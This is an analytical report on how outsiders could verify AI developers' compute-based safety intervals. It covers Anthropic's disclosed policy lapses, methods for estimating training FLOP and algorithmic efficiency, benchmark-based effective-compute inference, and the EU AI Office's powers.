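Outsiders know of the three-day overrun and the missing sixfold buffer because Anthropic disclosed them. The October 2024 review, on the page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists two other lapses. Anthropic replaced the autonomy tasks specified in the policy without first updating the policy, though the text could be read as requiring that update. Some of its evaluations also omitted basic ways of getting better answers from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

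An outsider could not realistically have spotted the three-day overrun. If a developer dates its documents only by month, the gap between two documents is uncertain by about a month in either direction, and the gap between the tests is even more uncertain.

The missing buffer was the more serious lapse. The fourfold interval was safe only if models would fail the tests well before they reached a dangerous level. With a sixfold buffer, a model that passed would still be below that level after its effective compute had quadrupled, with a 1.5-fold margin left. If the real buffer in one domain was only threefold, a model could pass and then reach the dangerous level before its next assessment was due. Anthropic explained that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities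 were improving smoothly with scale. An outsider with every FLOP figure and date could have confirmed that the company had kept its interval, but could not have learned from them that the interval might be too long in this domain.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk and said it needed to track its own compliance better. But such a list can include only lapses the company noticed and chose to publish. Under version 3.4, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. If the company substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must promptly notify its board, but it only "may" notify the public. Completing an assessment a few days late would probably not count as a material risk. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

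### What the current policy lets Anthropic withhold

Version 3.4 requires a Risk Report to cover threat models, evidence about capabilities and behaviour, safeguards, and the company's reasoning about risk, but not training compute. Anthropic can therefore leave out FLOP figures without redacting anything, and a reader would see no sign that a figure was missing.

If a draft contained compute figures, Anthropic could remove them from the public version. Its stated grounds for redaction include public safety and intellectual property, which covers technical details of models and training methods. The company promises to keep redactions to a minimum and to disclose that each one exists. It also aims to give a brief reason for each, but warns that the reason will often be "very high-level". At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, so many people inside the company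 could notice a misleading omission.

External reviewers see more than the public but cannot disclose all of it. They receive the report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect the company's legal rights, and they comment publicly on whether the other redactions were reasonable. They must keep confidential "proprietary details such as model architecture, cost, or size". Training compute is not among these examples, but it is so closely tied to cost and size that a reviewer would be unwise to publish a FLOP figure. The policy otherwise lets reviewers publish concerns about the report or Anthropic's conduct. A reviewer could presumably write that a new model was much further ahead of the last one than the company had implied, without giving confidential details.

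Anthropic must arrange such a review if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the report has significant redactions. Redactions are significant if they would prevent a reader from judging whether they agree with the conclusions, and the company's own officers or governing bodies decide whether a report meets that description. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight duties under the policy, can also request a review, but that review may be private.

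### How much a ratio would give away

Developers have a serious competitive reason to keep FLOP figures secret. A rival that knew a model's training compute and could test its performance would learn how efficient the developer's methods were. If the rival also knew the hardware, it could estimate how long the run took and what it cost. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies spending heavily on computing infrastructure may regard compute as a core advantage and deliberately keep it secret.

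Security is a weaker reason for secrecy in this case. A FLOP total would not help anyone steal a model or build a weapon with it. A large algorithmic multiplier is more sensitive, because rivals and governments who learned that a developer had become five times as efficient would know there was a discovery worth looking for.

An effective-compute multiple reveals much less than either figure. A multiple of 3 could mean three times the compute with the same methods, or one and a half times the compute with methods twice as efficient. It also doesn't show whether the model is small or very large. A rival with a rough estimate of the baseline could use the multiple to estimate the successor's effective compute, with the same error, but could not separate the successor's FLOP from its efficiency. Multiples from several releases would reveal how fast the developer was advancing, though rivals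 can already judge that fairly well by testing its products. A developer still worried about disclosure could publish a range, such as "between two and three".

A yes-or-no statement about whether a developer exceeded its interval reveals the least, and Anthropic evidently considered one safe to publish for Opus 4.1. The multiple by which effective compute grew since the last assessment is more useful to a checker, even without FLOP figures. An employee, an auditor or a later disclosure could contradict a specific figure such as 3.2 much more easily than a claim of "below four", which also doesn't show outsiders whether the margin was comfortable or narrow.

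Developers could, with very little effort, state in every system card which model was the baseline and when they finished testing. Neither competition nor security is a good reason to withhold this information. Anthropic often names the comparison model already, and a rival would learn almost nothing from the date of a test on a released model.

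## Estimating training compute from public evidence

If a developer withholds a model's FLOP figure, outsiders can estimate it in two standard ways. They can work from the hardware, using the number of chips, how fast they ran and for how long, or from the model, using its size and the amount of data it was trained on. Both calculations are simple multiplication, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the inputs.

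### The two methods

The hardware-based method uses this formula:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

To apply it, an analyst:

1. finds or estimates how many chips the developer used and for how long;
2. looks up the chip's peak speed, in FLOP per second, on its data sheet;
3. multiplies by utilisation, the share of that peak speed the run actually achieved.

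Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical of large training runs, while *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Erben and colleagues, gives a wider range of 20–60%.

Epoch AI demonstrates the method on ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI also had to assume a number format, meaning how many bits the chips used to store each number. NVIDIA lists its H100 chip's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so confusing the two formats would double or halve the estimate.

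The parameter-based method needs no hardware details:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it processes. To process a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more, for a total of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If the developer goes through the data more than once, every pass counts. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters active for that token count.

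Epoch AI prefers the parameter-based method when it has the inputs, because this avoids guessing hardware utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method for regulators, partly because developers regard chip usage as less sensitive than a model's design and data.

### Llama 3.1 405B, worked both ways

Meta published the inputs for both methods when it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, so the model is a useful historical test. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion tokens:

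6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total. For the hardware-based method, the model card text on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page puts the 405B model at 30.84 million H100-hours. Meta calculated its utilisation against the 16-bit peak and got 38–43%, depending on the configuration. At 40%:

(3.084 × 10^7 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

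The second figure is 16% higher. About half of the gap arises because the parameter formula, for simplicity, leaves out most of the computation that relates each token to the others in a long text. When Erben and colleagues included that computation, they got 4.06 × 10^25. The rest of the gap would disappear if average utilisation had been 37%, just below Meta's published range.

Outsiders seldom have such complete information. Someone who knew the chip-hours but had to guess a utilisation of 30–50% would estimate between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If they also didn't know the number format, they could not rule out 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

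The two methods agree less well for the smaller models in the same family. The estimates in the table use 15 trillion training tokens for each of the two smaller models and 40% utilisation for all three.

| Model | H100-hours | Parameter-based FLOP | Hardware-based FLOP | Utilisation at which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 25% |
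| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 35% |

Meta's utilisation figures are for the 405B run. The smaller runs may have used their chips less efficiently, or their chip-hours may include other work. Erben and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the two methods' estimates differ by at most a factor of 2, but for the 8B model they differ by a factor of almost 3.

The discrepancy affects the ratio between two models as well as the totals. From the 70B model to the 405B one, training compute grew 6.0-fold by the parameter-based method and 4.4-fold by the hardware-based one. Under a sixfold interval like Google DeepMind's, and with no change in efficiency, an assessment would just be due by the first estimate but not by the second. The error in utilisation doesn't cancel in the ratio because the two runs apparently achieved different rates. The parameter-based ratio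 is probably better because it doesn't depend on utilisation.

### Missing inputs

For a mixture-of-experts model, an outsider has to know how many parameters are active for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion per token, an analyst who puts the full trillion into the formula will overstate the compute by a factor of 20. For a closed model, outsiders have to infer both the total and the active parameter counts.

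One way to infer a closed model's size is to test its factual knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put about 1,300 factual questions to models, many very obscure, reasoning that a model needs a certain number of parameters to store each fact. Li calibrated the test on 93 models of known size. The 90% interval for its size estimates spans about a factor of 3 in either direction, and a model that declines to answer will look smaller than it is. The older approach infers size from the speed and price of a developer's service, and Li puts its uncertainty at a factor of 2 or more.

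Li's test has another drawback for estimating FLOP. Among mixture-of-experts models, scores followed the total number of parameters more closely than the active number (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). The FLOP formula uses the active number, so even a perfect estimate of the total would not give the analyst the required figure.

The token count is even harder to infer, because developers can train similar models on very different amounts of data. Meta's scaling experiments implied that the best use of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP was a 402-billion-parameter model trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta trained. But Meta trained its smaller models on far more data than was optimal, to make them better for their size. An analyst who applied the 405B model's ratio of 39 tokens per parameter to the 8B model would expect 0.3 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and would underestimate its training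 compute by a factor of almost 50.

The formula undercounts compute for reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own training text and the 6 covers learning from a token but not writing it. Writing takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so if a model writes three tokens for each one it learns from, writing takes about as much compute as learning. To count this, an analyst would need to know how much text the model generated and how much of it the developer used for training. Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

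The hardware-based method automatically includes the compute used to generate training data, as long as the chip-hours cover it. It misses work done on other companies' machines, for example when a developer pays for a rival model's outputs. It also can't separate different jobs running on the same chip, so an analyst can't use it to apply a rule that counts only some kinds of computation.

### How Epoch AI estimates a closed model

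For closed models, Epoch AI infers the inputs from whatever evidence it can find, sometimes only a remark about cost. It took comments from Anthropic to mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 an hour, $30 million would pay for 15 million H100-hours. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, that gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But "a few tens" is vague, and prices and utilisation vary. Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26.

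Another developer, Inflection, reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make Inflection-2.5 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead, because Inflection had reported that figure for Inflection-2 and the newer model performed better. This estimate relies on a better model having used at least as much compute as its predecessor. Later models have made that assumption risky.

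Epoch AI linked GPT-4.5 to a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It used satellite images and an outside estimate to put the number of H100s at 40,000 to 100,000, and it estimated that the training run lasted 90 to 165 days. Both ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles. Epoch AI used them to estimate the cost of the run, but they can also be used to estimate its compute. Assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, the two low values give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the two high values give 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

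Electrical power is another clue to the number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B drew about 23 megawatts. An analyst who knew only the total power could divide it by 1.4 kilowatts to estimate the number of chips.

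Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) applies the same idea to a company's whole stock of chips. OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.6 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. To turn the power into chips, Epoch AI:

1. allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's figure includes cooling, which would leave less power for the chips;
2. assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year match the mix that Nvidia was selling a few months earlier;
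3. divides the power among the chip types according to what each one draws;
4. converts the result into H100s by comparing peak speeds.

The power-based estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the price of a chip-hour and got 1.64 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

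The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The estimate that it had 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025 comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests several possible explanations, including cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year, but doesn't settle on one. Separately, Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate that one Indiana campus built for Anthropic held the equivalent of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025. This is consistent with its estimate that Anthropic had the equivalent of more than a million H100s in total.

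A company's stock of chips gives only an upper bound on the compute used in any single training run, because the same chips also run experiments and serve customers. Epoch AI estimated from Anthropic's reported spending that the company had the equivalent of 209,000 H100s at the end of 2024. Training one model on all of them for 100 days, at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, would have used about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, released the following May, is about a fifth of that. Satellite images can show how large a data centre is, but not which model its owner is training there.

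### How reliable the estimates are

Epoch AI grades the compute estimates in its database as "confident" (accurate within a factor of 3), "likely" (within 10) or "speculative" (within about 30), depending on what the analyst had to guess. An estimate can still be "confident" if only the utilisation is missing. For MedBERT, a medical model, the developers did not report the number format or whether they had used the chip's faster circuits. These details could change the estimate by a factor of 4, so it is graded "likely". If the analyst has to guess both the hardware and the training time, the estimate is usually "speculative".

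For its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI uses different labels. GPT-4 is "low-precision" there but serves as an example of "speculative" in the guide to the database, so a reader can't translate one scale into the other. These are some of the entries:

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Label | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Reported hardware and duration |
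| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Comments on cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No figure | Speculative | Google's resources and the model's performance |
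| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | High-precision | Training time, hardware and company statements |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Training time, hardware and company statements |

The entry for GPT-4.5 looks much too low, because the evidence from Arizona implies two to nine times as much compute. In September 2025 Epoch AI wrote that it expected the model to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it put at around $500 million. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, $500 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is well inside the Arizona range. An outsider who took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP as the baseline for OpenAI's next model could have overstated the growth in compute several times over.

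Other estimates have held up better. The two methods produced similar estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, and estimates of OpenAI's total stock of chips at the end of 2025 were similar whether based on power or spending. But agreement on a company's total stock doesn't confirm the estimate for any one model.

### Newer models with less compute

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

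The explanation depends on post-training, the training that follows the long main phase, called pre-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then new techniques for teaching models to reason made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match the performance that previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

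OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments, data and time while Anthropic's models were consistently beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI instead post-trained a smaller model as heavily as it could. Such heavy post-training explains how a smaller model could outperform GPT-4.5 on many tasks. Epoch AI infers this choice from OpenAI's incentives and the resources required, and gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5.

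The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. Whether compute rose or fell between the two models therefore depends on whether experiments are counted. Effective compute may have risen either way. If GPT-5 used half the FLOP of GPT-4.5 with methods ten times as efficient, its effective compute would have been five times as high.

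Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to be temporary, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. But GPT-5 is not the only new model without a large increase in compute over its predecessor. On Epoch AI's figures, Gemini 1.5 Pro used about a third as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used barely more than Grok-3.

Public estimates have also fallen behind the newest models. Epoch AI's summary of its findings includes polling data from July 2026 but still lists Grok 4, which was out by September 2025, as the largest known training run. Developers have almost certainly had enough chips for larger runs. On the assumptions used for Anthropic's ceiling, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have performed about twelve times as many operations in 100 days as the Grok 4 run used. Larger runs may well have taken place, and the estimates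 are probably missing mainly because there is too little evidence to make them.

### What the estimates can decide

Epoch AI's estimates for two Anthropic models are too uncertain to show whether the increase in compute between them crossed a fourfold threshold. The estimates are 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 and 3.4 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 4.4. But Epoch AI thinks the true figure for Opus 4 is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, and its range for 3.7 Sonnet is wider still, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 18. Anthropic tested Opus 4 for dangerous capabilities anyway, so the uncertainty didn't matter in this case. If it had skipped the tests and claimed that the model was below the threshold, outsiders could not have used these estimates to refute the claim.

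The upper limit implied by Anthropic's stock of chips would not have shown that the company stayed within its interval either. That limit, 7 × 10^26 FLOP, is about 21 times the estimate for 3.7 Sonnet, so Anthropic could have exceeded the interval while staying well below the limit.

A much larger jump is easier to judge. Grok-3 appears to have used 15 times the compute of Grok-2, and Epoch AI had fairly good evidence for both. If each estimate is accurate to within a factor of 2, the 90% range for the ratio is about 5.7 to 41, entirely above four. If each is accurate only to within a factor of 3, the range starts at 3.2, so the ratio could be below four. xAI, which makes Grok, was not among the three developers that had promised an effective-compute interval, but a developer with a fourfold interval would have had trouble explaining such a jump.

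Jumps of that size have been unusual among the best models. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models from the previous two and a half years used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Developers made large gains in that period from better methods, and those gains cannot be measured by counting chips or parameters.

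## Checking the algorithmic multiplier

A developer can measure the algorithmic multiplier by experiment. Outsiders have to borrow an industry average or work backwards from benchmark scores.

### Measuring a multiplier by experiment

The experiment compares how much compute the old and new methods need to reach the same loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a paper on the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, gives the steps:

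1. choose a ladder of compute budgets, and train a model with each method at each budget;
2. record the final loss of every run, and join each method's results into a curve;
3. take the loss that the new method reached at one budget, and find the compute at which the old method's curve reaches the same loss;
4. divide that compute by the new method's budget.

Suppose the new methods reach a loss of 2.40 with 10^21 FLOP and the old methods need 4 × 10^21. The multiplier at that budget is 4. If the old methods never reached 2.40, the analyst extends their curve in a straight line.

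Small errors in measuring the loss can cause large errors in the multiplier. If the reducible part of the loss shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.05), a 1% error in measuring that part changes the multiplier by about 22%. The experiment can also be expensive. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes that companies report their efficiency gains, warns that accurate figures could require training extra models that a company will never use.

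An outsider can't repeat the experiment for secret methods, because it requires the full recipe for both the baseline and the new model, including the data. Data may contribute more to the multiplier than model design does. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while six years of better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that data was the main source of gains. If frontier developers' gains follow the same pattern, an outsider who learned a new model's design but not its data would miss most of the multiplier.

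Even with public recipes, estimates of the multiplier are unstable. The separate gains from the recipe and the dataset multiply to 44, but the 2025 recipe and dataset together were only about 15 times as efficient as those from 2019. NeoX, a newer recipe than GPT-2's, did better than it at every budget tested below 10^19 FLOP but worse at 10^19, possibly because of noise in the test. Patel and Han could only partly tune the training settings, and they expect that a coding or problem-solving benchmark would have given very different multipliers.

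### Industry-wide estimates

The idea of an average rate goes back at least to Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. They attributed a factor of 25 to algorithms, and thought this was probably too low.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference for language models. The researchers collected the size, amount of training data, publication date and loss on standard texts of about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which each parameter and each piece of data counts for more every year, at a constant rate. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.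 Halving every 8 months is a gain of 2.8 times a year, the same rate as in Anthropic's policy.

A check on one company needs reliable information about short periods or single innovations, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warned that their method doesn't provide it. The method also leaves out post-training. Anson Ho, the lead author, was more critical of the result in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). With updated data, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The formula also assumed that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls "clearly false".

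Gundlach and colleagues used experiments and extrapolation to reconstruct gains in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023, and estimated a factor of about 2.1 a year. The move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data together accounted for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more at larger scales, so a developer can appear to make algorithmic progress just by spending more compute on methods it already has.

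The measured rate then depends on the analyst's choice of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers. The baseline for a safety assessment is normally a recent Transformer, so a rate measured against older designs could credit the new model with gains that the baseline already had.

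Some other recent estimates are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used benchmark scores to estimate progress at 6 times a year, with a range of 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also uses benchmark scores, but tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute. This measures how fast followers catch up, and a developer improving on its own best model could progress much more slowly. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess of 10 times a year including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed, and Patel and Han found 1.57 for public recipes and data together.

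Agreement between two estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates of roughly 3- to 4-fold progress a year measure different things. Two concern training, and one concerns the cost of running models. Falling prices are an even worse measure of algorithmic progress, because they also reflect better hardware and companies' pricing decisions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 9- to 900-fold annual declines in the price of a given capability.

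### Sixteen months at constant compute

Suppose a developer trains a new model sixteen months after its baseline, with exactly the same number of FLOP. The compute ratio is one, so the effective-compute multiple equals the algorithmic multiplier. At the central estimate from 2024, the compute requirement halves twice in that time:

2^(16 ÷ 8) = 4

At a 5-month halving the multiple is 2^(16 ÷ 5), or about 9, and at a 14-month halving it is 2^(16 ÷ 14), or about 2. The same study therefore allows the developer to have used up about half of a fourfold interval, to have just reached its end, or to have gone more than twice as far as allowed. The other estimates widen the range in both directions:

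| Estimate | Gain per year | Multiple after 16 months | Months to reach fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | 1.8 | 37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 2.7 | 22 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8x | 4.0 | 16 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6x | 11 | 9 |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 22 | 7 |
| MIRI | 60x | 235 | 4 |

Even the right row wouldn't give a particular developer's rate, because each figure is an average over many developers and usually over many years. The confidence interval measures uncertainty about that average, not how much companies differ or how unevenly one company's discoveries arrive. Even if the industry average is 2.8 times a year, one developer might improve by 2 times a year and reach a multiple of 2.5 after sixteen months, while another improves by 4 times a year and reaches 6.3. The second rate is realistic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,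 guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving by about 4 times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

A checker can still use an average rate to decide when to start asking questions. At every rate in the table except the slowest, a developer with a twofold interval like OpenAI's would exceed it within sixteen months, even with no growth in compute.

### Inferring effective compute from benchmarks

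The alternative is to measure how much better the new model performs and convert the difference into compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the work of Ho, Denain and colleagues, is the most developed public tool for this. It combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, even if no two models took the same set of tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

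expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores alone and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

The formula fits reasonably well. In the 2025 paper, which used 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 for those with more than 40. (An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction.)

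Nothing in the index refers to compute, so a checker needs a second relationship. Among models built with the same recipe, Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. If k is the slope of that line, a gain in capability of ΔC implies:

effective-compute multiple = e^(ΔC ÷ k)

The paper could estimate the slope k from only three families of models, all from Meta, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 on its original scale. At the average slope, a gain of 0.233 corresponds to a multiple of 4. The same gain corresponds to a multiple of 3.2 at the highest slope and 7.0 at the lowest.

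*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a slope of about 6.5 points on the public index for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. At that slope, doubling effective compute raises the score by about 4.5 points, and quadrupling it by about 9.

Llama 3.1 provides a test of this conversion because Meta published enough to calculate the compute. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, which covers models up to September 2025, the 70B version scores 125.57 and the 405B version 128.07. The 2.5-point gap converts to a multiple of about 1.5. But the two models share essentially the same recipe, and the larger one took 6.0 times as much compute, so the true multiple should be about 6. A checker relying on the index would have missed a sixfold increase. Ho, Denain and colleagues also found an unusually low slope for this model family, which they could not explain.

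The index is more useful for Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic said was below the fourfold threshold relative to Opus 4. Without extended thinking, Opus 4 scores 138.36 and Opus 4.1 scores 138.59. The difference corresponds to a 1.04-fold increase in effective compute at the standard slope, and about a 1.2-fold increase at the much lower slope that the two Llama models imply. This supports Anthropic's claim, but not conclusively, because at the lower slope a fourfold increase would raise the score by only about 1.9 points. A modest error in the two scores could hide an increase that large.

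The index can show gains that a FLOP count misses. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but it scores 13.5 points higher, which converts to a multiple of about 8. Much of that gain came from post-training, so not all of it would count under a definition like Anthropic's, which referred to the pretrained model. Outsiders can't separate out the post-training gain because the public scores are for finished models.

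A model's score can even rise without more training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 138.07 when it answers directly and 142.50 when it may first write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. The difference converts to a doubling of effective compute, though both scores come from the same model. A checker therefore has to compare models at matching settings, which is awkward when the older model has no reasoning setting.

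Developers can also tune their models for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI accepts that this leads it to overestimate some models, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. Scores also vary by subject. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall in September 2026, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. That six-point gap corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 in effective compute, more than the whole of OpenAI's old interval. Anthropic's criterion concerned areas relevant to catastrophic risk, which a general index covers only in part.

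The index is least precise for the strongest models, because they get nearly everything right. On ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, Epoch AI puts α at 0.21. At that value, a rise from 50% to 53% adds 0.6 index points, or about 9% more effective compute, while a rise from 95% to 98% adds 4.5 points, or a doubling. Developers with private tests have the same difficulty. Anthropic has its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of those benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on which earlier model it took as the turning point.

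### Whether performance makes the multiplier unnecessary

One could object that this conversion is unnecessary. A model is dangerous because of what it can do, and effective compute is only a way to predict that. If outsiders can measure a model's abilities directly, they may not need to know how efficiently the developer trained it.

For the promises now in force at Anthropic and Google, which depend on capability rather than a multiple, the objection is largely right.

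Performance can't replace the multiplier in checking a numerical interval unless the checker knows how much the baseline would have improved with more compute. Finding that out means training the baseline's recipe at several sizes, which is half of the experiment that outsiders can't run. A general-purpose slope for performance against compute is a poor substitute. For Llama 3.1, it gave an answer that was wrong by a factor of four. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that the usual conversion assumes better methods help equally at every scale, and calls for efficiency measurements at several scales to test this.

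Outsiders also get their measurements late, because a model can cross the fourfold threshold months before they have access to it. And scores alone don't show why a model improved. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's unusually large gains, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models and so could not determine whether Anthropic had simply used more compute. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks. An outsider with both a FLOP ratio and a performance-based multiple could at least check one against the other. If a developer reported six times the compute but only three times the effective compute, its new methods would apparently be half as efficient as its old ones, and it would need to explain why.

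## What the EU AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to order AI developers to hand over many of the figures they keep from the public. The office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task. Those rules apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They therefore cover Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

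The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Office's enforcement powers. For models already on the EU market by that date, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

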